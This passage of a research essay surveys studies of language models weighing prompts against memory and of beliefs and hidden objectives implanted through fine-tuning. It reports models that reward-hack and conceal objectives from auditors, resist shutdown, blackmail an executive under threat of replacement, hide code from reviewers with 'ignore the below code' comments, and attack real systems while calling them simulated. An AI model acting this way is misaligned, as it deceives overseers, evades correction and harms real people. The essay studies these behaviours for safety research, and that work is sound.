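In newer models, too, the two answers separate late. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) applied the logit lens to 31 models from four families, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, and found a decisive gap between the two answers only in the second half of the network. But the logit lens detects only information already in the form the model uses for output, and it is unreliable in early layers. Minder's experiments do not depend on the lens in the same way when they switch the final answer, and they place the choice between context and memory around the middle of the network. If that is right, the losing answer might never reach the final position.

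The comparison with a visual illusion is therefore only partly apt. Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion says they are equal but still sees them as unequal. GPT-2 resembles this person when it outputs "Google" with "Apple" close behind, and the statement affects its processing of the first "iPhone" no more than belief is supposed to affect early vision. But people can't stop seeing the illusion when an experimenter asks them to, whereas an instruction seems to determine which answer Minder's Llama retrieves. That is more like directing attention, which Pylyshyn treated as separate from early vision.

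### Copying a word and using a fact

Even if recall is fixed, the model's answer follows the statement, so replacing "Google" with "Nokia" should change the answer to "Nokia". This change is consistent with coherent sensitivity, since the new statement supports the new answer. It is also consistent with a process that repeats whatever followed the same words last time, without using what the statement means. The two explanations can be distinguished in cases where the statement's wording and meaning support different answers.

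GPT-2's answers depended mostly on the prompt's wording. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with "Fact Check" or "Validate", either of which gives a reader some reason to doubt the next sentence. The share of memorised answers changed little, from 5.0 per cent to 3.4 and 6.3 per cent respectively. But when they replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), the share was 49.8 per cent on a similar set of prompts. The question calls for the same information without the repetition.

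In a sharper test, Fouilhé's team negated the statements, changing prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London", and checked whether each Pythia model preferred the city named in the prompt (London) or the correct one (Warsaw). The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, chose the named city in 96 per cent of cases before the change and 97 per cent after it, so it was copying the name despite the negation. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the share fell from 51 to 9 per cent. Larger Pythia models therefore respond to more than the presence of the city's name.

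The models also respond to irrelevant text. A passage of about 128 tokens on plant cells, placed between the statement and the question, raised the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that matched the statement from 29 to 93 per cent. The same kind of passage lowered Qwen3-4B's share by 28 percentage points.

Repetition does not explain the newer models' behaviour either. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt ended with a question, but did so 71 per cent of the time when it ended with "The capital of Poland is", which repeats the statement and should have encouraged copying the stated capital. Starting that sentence with "Of course" raised the figure to 95 per cent. "Of course" may suggest that the writer wants the well-known answer, but the plain sentence and the question call for the same answer. The team gave these models raw text without the usual conversation format,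 so the differences might be smaller in ordinary use.

### Answers that copying cannot supply

A better way to rule out copying is to require the model to combine the stated fact with another one. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the memorised fact that Paris is in France but still use the memorised fact that the tower is in Paris.

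This question is a poor test on its own, because "Italy" is in the prompt and a model could get it right by copying. It becomes useful alongside another of their examples, in which New York moves to Canada and the question about the tower stays the same. The correct answer is then "France", but copying would give "Canada". Their question about which language people would speak in Paris if it were in Spain is even harder to answer by copying, because "Spanish" isn't in the prompt.

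Their main experiments on large models used yes/no questions about causes. One example pairs the false premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand with the question of whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. To answer, the model has to combine the premise with the memorised fact that cacti grow in deserts. When the premise agreed with what the models had memorised, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. Both fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance, when the premise contradicted it.

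The models may have been unsure whether to answer for the real world or the imagined one, and Jeripity Venkata's results show how much that can matter. Further training of GPT-4o on 160 worked examples should have cleared up this confusion, but it helped only slightly with contradictory premises. For premises that were new but not contradictory, it raised accuracy from between 60 and 75 per cent to about 90.

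Minder and colleagues found the same weakness with arithmetic. If the prompt says that 5 = 9, then (5 + 1)/2 should equal 5. A model that relies on memory would answer 3, and one that copies from the prompt would answer 9. Their Llama model did much worse on such problems than on questions about capitals, and did better when the prompt stated the final result. So the direction that selects context over memory may mainly select an answer to copy, and does not guarantee that the model will work out what follows from the context.

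More recent models can reason from unfamiliar facts, but less accurately than from familiar ones. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia introductions and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure the same. They then asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine did worse on the invented version. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so they were not simply substituting memorised facts for stated ones. The invented documents may have been harder to read, since GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on the reasoning questions and on questions whose answers the document stated outright.

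## Facts and objectives implanted by training

When GPT-2 is given the false sentence that Google developed the iPhone, the sentence competes with a fact stored in its weights. Researchers can also change the weights by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. The model can then give a false answer that its prompt never mentions.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described a way to implant facts by training a model on invented documents. A researcher describes a world in which a false claim is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model divides this description into key facts, lists types of document that might naturally mention each fact, proposes ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. The target model then learns to predict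 the text of about 40,000 of them, much as it originally learned from web pages. The documents are not conversations, so the training includes no examples of giving a user the false answer.

The claims can also be about the model itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 invented key facts intended to make a model change its own outputs. Each fact has 75 document types with 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea is used for one to ten documents. *Social Priors* (2026) extends the method to beliefs about the people who use a model.

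Wang's team loosely define believing a claim as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, so a model can partly believe something. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The model then used this cubic law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of the cubic law and the real inverse-square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse-square law.

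### Three measures of depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) proposes three measures of how deeply a model believes an implanted claim: whether it uses the claim in distantly related reasoning, whether it keeps believing the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for genuine knowledge. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, by asking it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and by having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

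They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods of doing so. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by Claude. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly. It treats a weight matrix as a lookup table whose keys are activations, and links the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to a new answer. The third was training on synthetic documents.

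Direct editing did poorly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others. This was a hard test for AlphaEdit, because the method works best on short facts and the team had to break each detailed story into many one-sentence edits. More edits per claim did not reliably help.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the claims when reasoning about distantly related questions, but the model usually maintained the claims under challenge only when they came from the documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on the claims implanted by documents. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

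How well a claim took hold depended on how plausible it was:

| Type of false claim | Example | Survived challenges | Escaped a specially trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | All |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | 3 of 5 |
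| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | None |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | None |

The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60 per cent of the variation on most measures.

The last column needs explanation. Slocum's team first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, and the model readily gave those up when challenged. An ordinary truth probe therefore doesn't distinguish a lasting belief from a premise the model is going along with.

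In a harder test, the team implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If the probe classifies an unseen implanted claim as false, the activations must still contain something that distinguishes the claim from genuine knowledge.

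That difference may not reflect disbelief. Some of the features the probe relied on respond to hypothetical situations, and others respond to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly have detected how the model learned a claim. Including true claims implanted in the same way reduces this problem, but the documents for true claims may use fewer such words.

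A belief should also affect neighbouring beliefs without disturbing unrelated ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to look for this in two models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but beliefs that should have stayed the same shifted too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related beliefs did not always shift much.

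### Learning from documents marked as false

Continuing to defend a claim when challenged is an ambiguous sign of belief. Knowledge survives bad arguments, but here the challenger was right and often pointed out real contradictions. Under Pylyshyn's criterion, a good reason to doubt a claim should weaken the claim's effect. By that standard, the prompted model that gave up the false claim behaved more coherently than the trained model that defended it.

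Training also seems to implant false claims even when the documents give reasons to doubt them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the specific errors. Both notices weakened the model's belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false, but this understanding had little influence on what it learned from them.

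Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained it on conversations in which the prompt described the claims as false and told the model to act as if they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer showed belief in them. Slocum's team suggest that training can change how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have learned to make these claims only when told to pretend. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, so the format matters too.

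### A belief joined to a goal

An implanted claim can guide action even if the model rejects it on reflection. Wang's team prompted a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. They also trained it on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments. The prompt didn't mention comments, and the claim alone gives no reason to write one, so the behaviour makes sense only if the model combined the claim with the instruction to hide flaws. Yet when asked to compare the claim with the truth, the model nearly always recognised that it was false. Stating the claim in the prompt also produced the comments, so the training was not essential.

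The goal in that experiment was in the prompt, but in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used training to implant both a belief and a goal. The belief was about *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 quirks that reward models supposedly score highly, such as recommending films, adding chocolate to recipes and writing whole numbers with a decimal point. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

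The most informative quirks are those the model read about but never practised. Suppose adding chocolate to recipes is one of them. If the model has only acquired habits, it will go on recommending films and writing "31.0 days", but it will have no reason to add chocolate. It would have a reason if it aimed to get high scores from reward models and believed that they score recipes with chocolate more highly. This is a stronger test than the maze experiments, where the network's goal and habits came from the same practice.

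Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B. After training on the documents, the model wrote several answers to each of many prompts. The researchers counted the quirks in each answer and trained the model to prefer the two answers with the most over the two with the fewest. They used 46 quirks and held out 5, removing any example where a held-out quirk appeared or would have been relevant. (The remaining quirk was presumably the reward models' supposed dislike of answers that admit to flaws in training, which the team used later to teach concealment.)

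They then tested the model on 100 new prompts for each of ten quirks, five trained directly and five held out. The preference training made both kinds more common, but a model trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers did not generalise to the held-out quirks. Training on the documents and on some of the quirks is therefore not always enough to produce the others, and the preference training seems to have taught the model something more general than a set of habits.

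The content of the documents clearly shaped the new behaviour, since a model that had merely become eccentric would be unlikely to show these particular quirks. The evidence that the model wanted high scores is weaker, because it may instead have been behaving as it believed AI models behave. When a user asked why it had added the odds "1:28" to a percentage, the model blamed reward models but also called this a common trait of language models. Training on descriptions of a behaviour can be enough to produce it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an AI system called PRISM-4. Models told that they were PRISM-4 then behaved as the documents described, although they had seen no demonstrations.

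Changing the model's belief after it has acquired the goal would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then learned that reward models dislike film recommendations but that AI systems still make them, it should stop recommending films if it is seeking high scores, but continue if it is imitating other AI systems.

### What auditors could find

Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them its objective, and three teams discovered it. The model had learned to hide its objective only when speaking as an assistant, and some methods exploited this. It revealed something about the reward-model biases in 11.4 per cent of samples when continuing a third-person description of the assistant, and in 1.2 per cent when writing the user's next message.

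Neither method worked on the Llama version after its concealment training. Before that training, the model readily attributed its use of odds and its film recommendations to reward-model bias. Afterwards, it told the same user that it simply found odds a helpful way to express probabilities.

Sheshadri and Gupta's team examined the trained model's activations using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, before Llama was trained on any of the documents. They summed each feature's activity at the token that introduces the assistant's turn and examined the 20 most active features. One of them, number 30277, was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film, or urged the user to vote. It was also active on passages in the training documents that described the quirks or mentioned an invented Oxford study of them. The three behaviours have little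 in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so the feature may link the quirks to the training documents.

The evidence for that link is limited. In the original Llama, the feature mainly responds to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. The team did not report suppressing the feature to see whether the quirks stopped, so they have not shown that the model uses it. It is also unclear whether an auditor who didn't already know about the quirks would have recognised the pattern.

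A later analysis, *When are concealment features learned*, compares features across the stages of this model's training. It builds on earlier work that found 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment. At least one of these features was absent from the original Llama, so it came from the subsequent training.

An ordinary truth probe could not show whether the model has the objective of scoring well with reward models. It might show that the model represents "reward models favour film recommendations" as true, but a model without that objective could do the same.

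*AuditBench* tested auditing on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Researchers implanted each behaviour through either documents or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Runs that succeeded (per cent) |
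|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5 |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

With the raw texts, the investigator succeeded in 83 to 87 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. The texts helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Tools that read or changed activations also helped mainly with the document-trained models, and sparse autoencoders helped little with either kind.

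Models trained on documents that implant a claim may be unusually easy to audit. Slocum's team found that this training can make the claim's topic prominent even in activations on unrelated text, and that asking a model about its surprising beliefs often reveals the claim. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduces the effect. Researchers also gave each of these models a particular trait, which they knew how to recognise. An objective that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave fewer traces, and auditors would have no list of quirks to compare it with.

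### When an implanted belief fails to guide later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested implanted beliefs by training the model again. They used *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate cheating with bad character. A training prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent the unrelated misbehavior. They asked whether an implanted belief would do the same.

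Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum's team, describing reward hacking favourably even under hostile questioning. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests it could pass only by cheating.

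The belief did not prevent wider misbehaviour. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, which included framing a colleague and blackmailing someone to prevent monitoring, the model's four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had already increased misbehaviour on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remained without that test. A prompt calling the cheating acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour in models that had not seen the documents.

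This result reverses the ranking of prompts and documents in Slocum's experiments, where it was harder to argue a model out of a claim implanted by documents. Here, a statement in the prompt had more influence on what the model learned from its own actions. The prompt may work because it makes each act of cheating something the developer has allowed, whereas the model may not apply a general belief about reward hacking when it writes code.

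In another experiment, documents did affect how later training changed the model's other behaviour, as with the held-out quirks. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers judge actions mainly by their consequences. Neither these documents alone nor learning to cheat alone substantially increased such reasoning in the model's answers to moral questions. A model that was trained on the documents and also learned to cheat reasoned this way much more often.

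Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. The model learned that link from far more text than the 200 million tokens used to counter it. But the two sets of documents also differed in subject and in how specific their claims were, and the experiments covered only one model and one set of coding problems. More documents, or documents about the exact forms of cheating in those problems, might have worked better.

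## Agents told different things about their situation

An *agent* is a language model that acts by running commands or using other tools. Most of its information about its situation comes from its prompt. When an agent misbehaves, researchers can change one statement in the prompt and run the agent again. This helps them narrow down the cause, because several explanations usually fit the same behavior. An agent that blocks its own shutdown might value survival, be trying to finish its task, or be unsure which of two instructions takes priority.

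### Shutting down an agent before it finishes

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, expanding on their 2025 results. Each model worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that fetching another problem would shut down the computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown script and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time, but that most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

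In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions. They counted the model as complying if its next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance (per cent) |
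|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7 |
| The prompt warns of a shutdown and tells the model to allow it | 84 |
| The prompt adds that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100 |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100 |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100 |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in those conditions is probably below 0.3 per cent.

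The last row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. An agent that valued staying switched on would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. The threat of being wiped is a weaker test than it seems, because the researchers added it to a prompt that already produced perfect compliance. A mild preference for survival could have been outweighed by the clear instruction. If they had added the threat to the 84 per cent condition, such a preference could have lowered compliance.

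The 7 per cent figure treats any other action as a failure, including submitting the answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the other 93 per cent of runs. The prompt that raised compliance from 84 to 100 per cent changed the order of priority, but it also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing.

Schlatter's team, at Palisade Research, replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete the task. But they disputed that a clear instruction removes the behaviour. In their own tests, the wording about precedence had not eliminated resistance, and some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts and confirmed that these worked less well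 than the ones they had written themselves.

Ambiguity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless an explicit prohibition can be ambiguous to a model. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the opening text where a developer sets out how the model should behave, than when it appeared in the user's message. This is hard to reconcile with any sensible reading of the prompt, because the instruction means the same thing in both places and developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more weight. The models' behavior therefore varies coherently with which instruction matters more, but it also varies with features of the prompt that should have no effect or the opposite effect.

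In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, a critic argued that explaining the resistance as "ambiguity" leaves out the worrying part. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so an agent that resists shutdown to finish its maths could resist in many other settings by the same reasoning. Clear instructions might outweigh this reasoning without removing it. A defender of the post answered that a narrower account is enough to explain the results, in which the agent protects only the task it has just received. Both accounts predict that the agent will comply when the instruction is clear or when no work remains. Telling the agent that another copy will finish the problems after the shutdown might help distinguish them. If it still resisted, it would not be doing so to protect that task.

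### Varying the goal and the threat

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company, where a model could find an opportunity to blackmail an executive or leak confidential documents. They separately varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the agent's prompt and whether the company was about to replace the agent. The models did not blackmail anyone when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement, but either one alone could be enough for some models to misbehave.

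Like the drawer prompts, this design helps separate explanations that a single version could not. An agent that misbehaves when it faces replacement and its goal is also at risk might be protecting either itself or the goal. Some models misbehaved with only one of the two threats present, so neither survival nor the assigned goal explains every case. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced it but did not stop it, as with the shutdown script.

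Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers sorted runs by what the model wrote rather than setting its belief themselves, so something else about a run could have affected both what it wrote and what it did. For instance, a model might be more likely to mention a test when it is already considering how its behaviour will look.

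### Telling an agent that its target is a real person

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) investigated incidents that tested the same belief more severely. The institute was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that when the institute first reported the behaviour in August, it did not yet know when the agent had understood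 that its actions were real.

If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The correction did not lower the attack rate.

One explanation is that Mythos 5 did not believe the statement, which was false in the replays because the person existed only in the simulation. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. A model that had recognized the simulation should have answered that nobody would be harmed. They found similar results in models from other companies,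 though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

However, the answer and the attack came from different runs. A direct question makes the model consider whether anyone could get hurt, which it may not do while working on the exercise. So the model may have had enough information to recognise the harm without considering it when choosing what to do. That would resemble the maze model of Luo and colleagues, whose activations often ranked a better move first while it chose a worse one.

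### Explaining away the evidence

In the exercises that Anthropic examined in September 2026, the original prompt falsely stated that the models had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them, and several Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had believed these systems were part of the simulation, because their written reasoning repeatedly described the systems that way. The company withdrew that conclusion after more tests.

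Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as real at only 1 per cent of its steps. It described the output as simulated at 72 per cent and didn't address the question at the rest. Part of the gap arises because the separate copies had to say whether the output was real, whereas the agent did not.

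It was also reasonable for the agent to discount the evidence somewhat, because it had been told in its prompt that it was offline. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 that the internet was simulated, and each new observation was twice as likely on the real internet. After one observation, the odds would still be about 50 to 1 in favour of a simulation. After ten independent observations, they would be about 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet, because the evidence multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An agent can explain away a single odd result, but it should become less sure as these results accumulate.

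Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic stopped the recorded run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent settled on its harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. About 180 steps later, the figure was around 15 per cent, and it later stayed near zero for a long stretch. It then jumped to about 40 per cent after the system compressed the earlier record into a summary. This change of format seems to have caused the rise, after hundreds of steps of evidence had failed to produce one.

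Anthropic then edited the record just before a chosen step and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added signs that the network was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. The share of replays in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45 per cent. Adding signs of a simulation also made little difference to its actions.

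When the output directly before the step stated that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Unambiguous evidence therefore changed its behaviour, but evidence that the machine might be real was not enough to stop it.

This seems to conflict with the UK institute's result, where telling the model that its target was real made no difference. The two statements concerned different things, a network connection and a person, in different exercises. Timing may matter too. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were within the exercise:

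| Steps the model took after the reminder, before the harmful one | Replays in which it stopped (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 |
| No reminder | 0 |

The reminder lost more than half its effect after three steps, although its meaning had not changed. The statement about the live machine came immediately before the step it was meant to influence, so its effect might also have faded if other steps had come between them.

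### Real, but permitted

Claude Opus 4.7 shows why insensitivity to one fact is not enough to convict an agent of ignoring its situation. In its exercise, it mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name. Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery with various additions:

| Addition to the record | Replays with any action against the company (per cent) | Replays with more than reading its data (per cent) |
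|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 21 |
| A registration record for a business several years old | 67 | 17 |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23 | 2 |
| A note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0 | 0 |

The registration record had almost no effect, but Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, and said so 89 per cent of the time when asked directly. It also believed that it had permission, apparently because the company's site was reachable from the exercise, and it affirmed this 75 per cent of the time. The notice contradicted that second belief, and the attacks largely stopped. An agent with coherent sensitivity would behave this way if it had been acting on a false belief about permission.

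The belief had little support. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. Both effective additions also come close to being instructions. An agent that reads a notice forbidding access might conclude that it lacks permission, or it might obey the notice without having any view about permission. Adding a fact that removes the permission without forbidding anything, such as evidence that the company has never heard of the exercise, would distinguish these possibilities.

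The third agent, an internal research model, concluded after long deliberation that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped. It stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point, so the original outcome was lucky. Replacing the name with a fictitious one, or making other details look fake, reduced the rate to zero. Writing the opening of the agent's reasoning for it had a much larger effect. The agent stopped in every replay when the opening stated that the company was real, in none when it stated that the internet was simulated, and in 14 per cent when the opening was neutral.

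The neutral opening is a useful control because it shows that interrupting the model's reasoning has some effect by itself. The remaining difference suggests that the belief guides this model's actions once it is part of the reasoning about what to do next. The model failed to form that belief from the evidence, and it had reasons to avoid doing so, since it had a task and no approved way to give up. When Anthropic's prompt gave it a command to end an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every replay soon after its original target went offline.

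### Why newer models attack less

Anthropic also built a fully simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

For those models, the rate is therefore a product:

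P(harmful action) = P(writes that it is fake) × P(harmful action, given that it writes this).

A drop in the first factor could mean that the model judges evidence more fairly, or only that it is more cautious about what it writes down. A drop in the second means that it behaves better even when it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic reports that both factors were lower in the newer models than in Mythos 5, and suspects that changes in training caused the drop. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a similar improvement in its own replays but could not rule out that the newer models were behaving well because they recognised a test.

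The two organisations thus worry about opposite effects of the same belief. A model that thinks it is being tested may do harm because it thinks the people in the scenario aren't real, or avoid harm because it thinks it is being graded. The model's written reasoning may not show which is happening, so researchers have looked for the belief in its activations.

### Steering a model away from "this is a test"

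In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. They first trained it on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during tests but not in ordinary use. The documents also described a cue that always indicates a test. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote more type hints when its prompt suggested a test.

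The team then steered the model towards the activations typical of ordinary use, and the model wrote code as it would outside a test, even when the cue was present. They had obtained the steering vector from the original model, before the extra training, so the newly learned link between tests and type hints must have come from the trained model and not from the vector. This is better evidence than if they had searched the trained model for a vector that removed type hints.

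The vector may change coding style as well as the belief. One way to check is to train a second model on the opposite rule, so that it writes type hints in ordinary use but not in tests. If the vector affects type hints only by changing the belief, it should add them in one model and remove them in the other. If it removed them in both, it would resemble a vector that makes the word "box" more likely regardless of where the key is.

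Anthropic tried a similar intervention on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and described it in the system card (2025), which reports the model's pre-release tests. Researchers suppressed internal features related to fake or suspicious content while testing the model for misbehaviour. Suppressing some of these features made misbehaviour more common, while suppressing randomly chosen features as a control did not have a comparable effect.

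The random-vector control addresses the possibility that any large disturbance might damage a model's restraint along with everything else, but it doesn't show which meaningful change was responsible. Features for suspicious content may also help a model notice that an email is a trap or that a request is improper. Suppressing them could make the model more trusting in general, and a more trusting agent might behave worse even if its belief about being tested stayed the same. Vectors for related ideas, such as distrust of a sender, would be a stricter comparison than random ones.

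Even a vector that affected only thoughts about testing would combine several beliefs. "This is a test" implies that the people are not real, that somebody will read the transcript, and often that the task has a hidden purpose. Gemini failed to comply in some runs of the shutdown experiments, and in 33 per cent of those runs it raised the possibility that the warning was part of the real challenge. The figure rose to 89 per cent when the prompt had warned it in advance. A model that treats the warning as a possible puzzle may try to solve it by getting around the shutdown.

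Believing that nobody is real and believing that somebody is watching can have opposite effects on an agent's behaviour. This may be why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it suspected a test, while the newer models in Anthropic's exercise suspected a test in every case where they did harm. A vector that contrasts tests with ordinary use would change both beliefs at once, so its effect might depend on which belief mattered more in a given scenario. Researchers could vary the beliefs separately by telling an agent that the people are real and evaluators are watching, or that the people are simulated and nobody will read the results.

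In one follow-up question, Anthropic came close to varying only whether Mythos 5 was told it was being observed. When the question included an assurance that operators would not read the answer, the model acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent without it. The assurance has no bearing on whether the targets were real, so it apparently changed what the model would report.

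### A belief voiced, decoded and acted on

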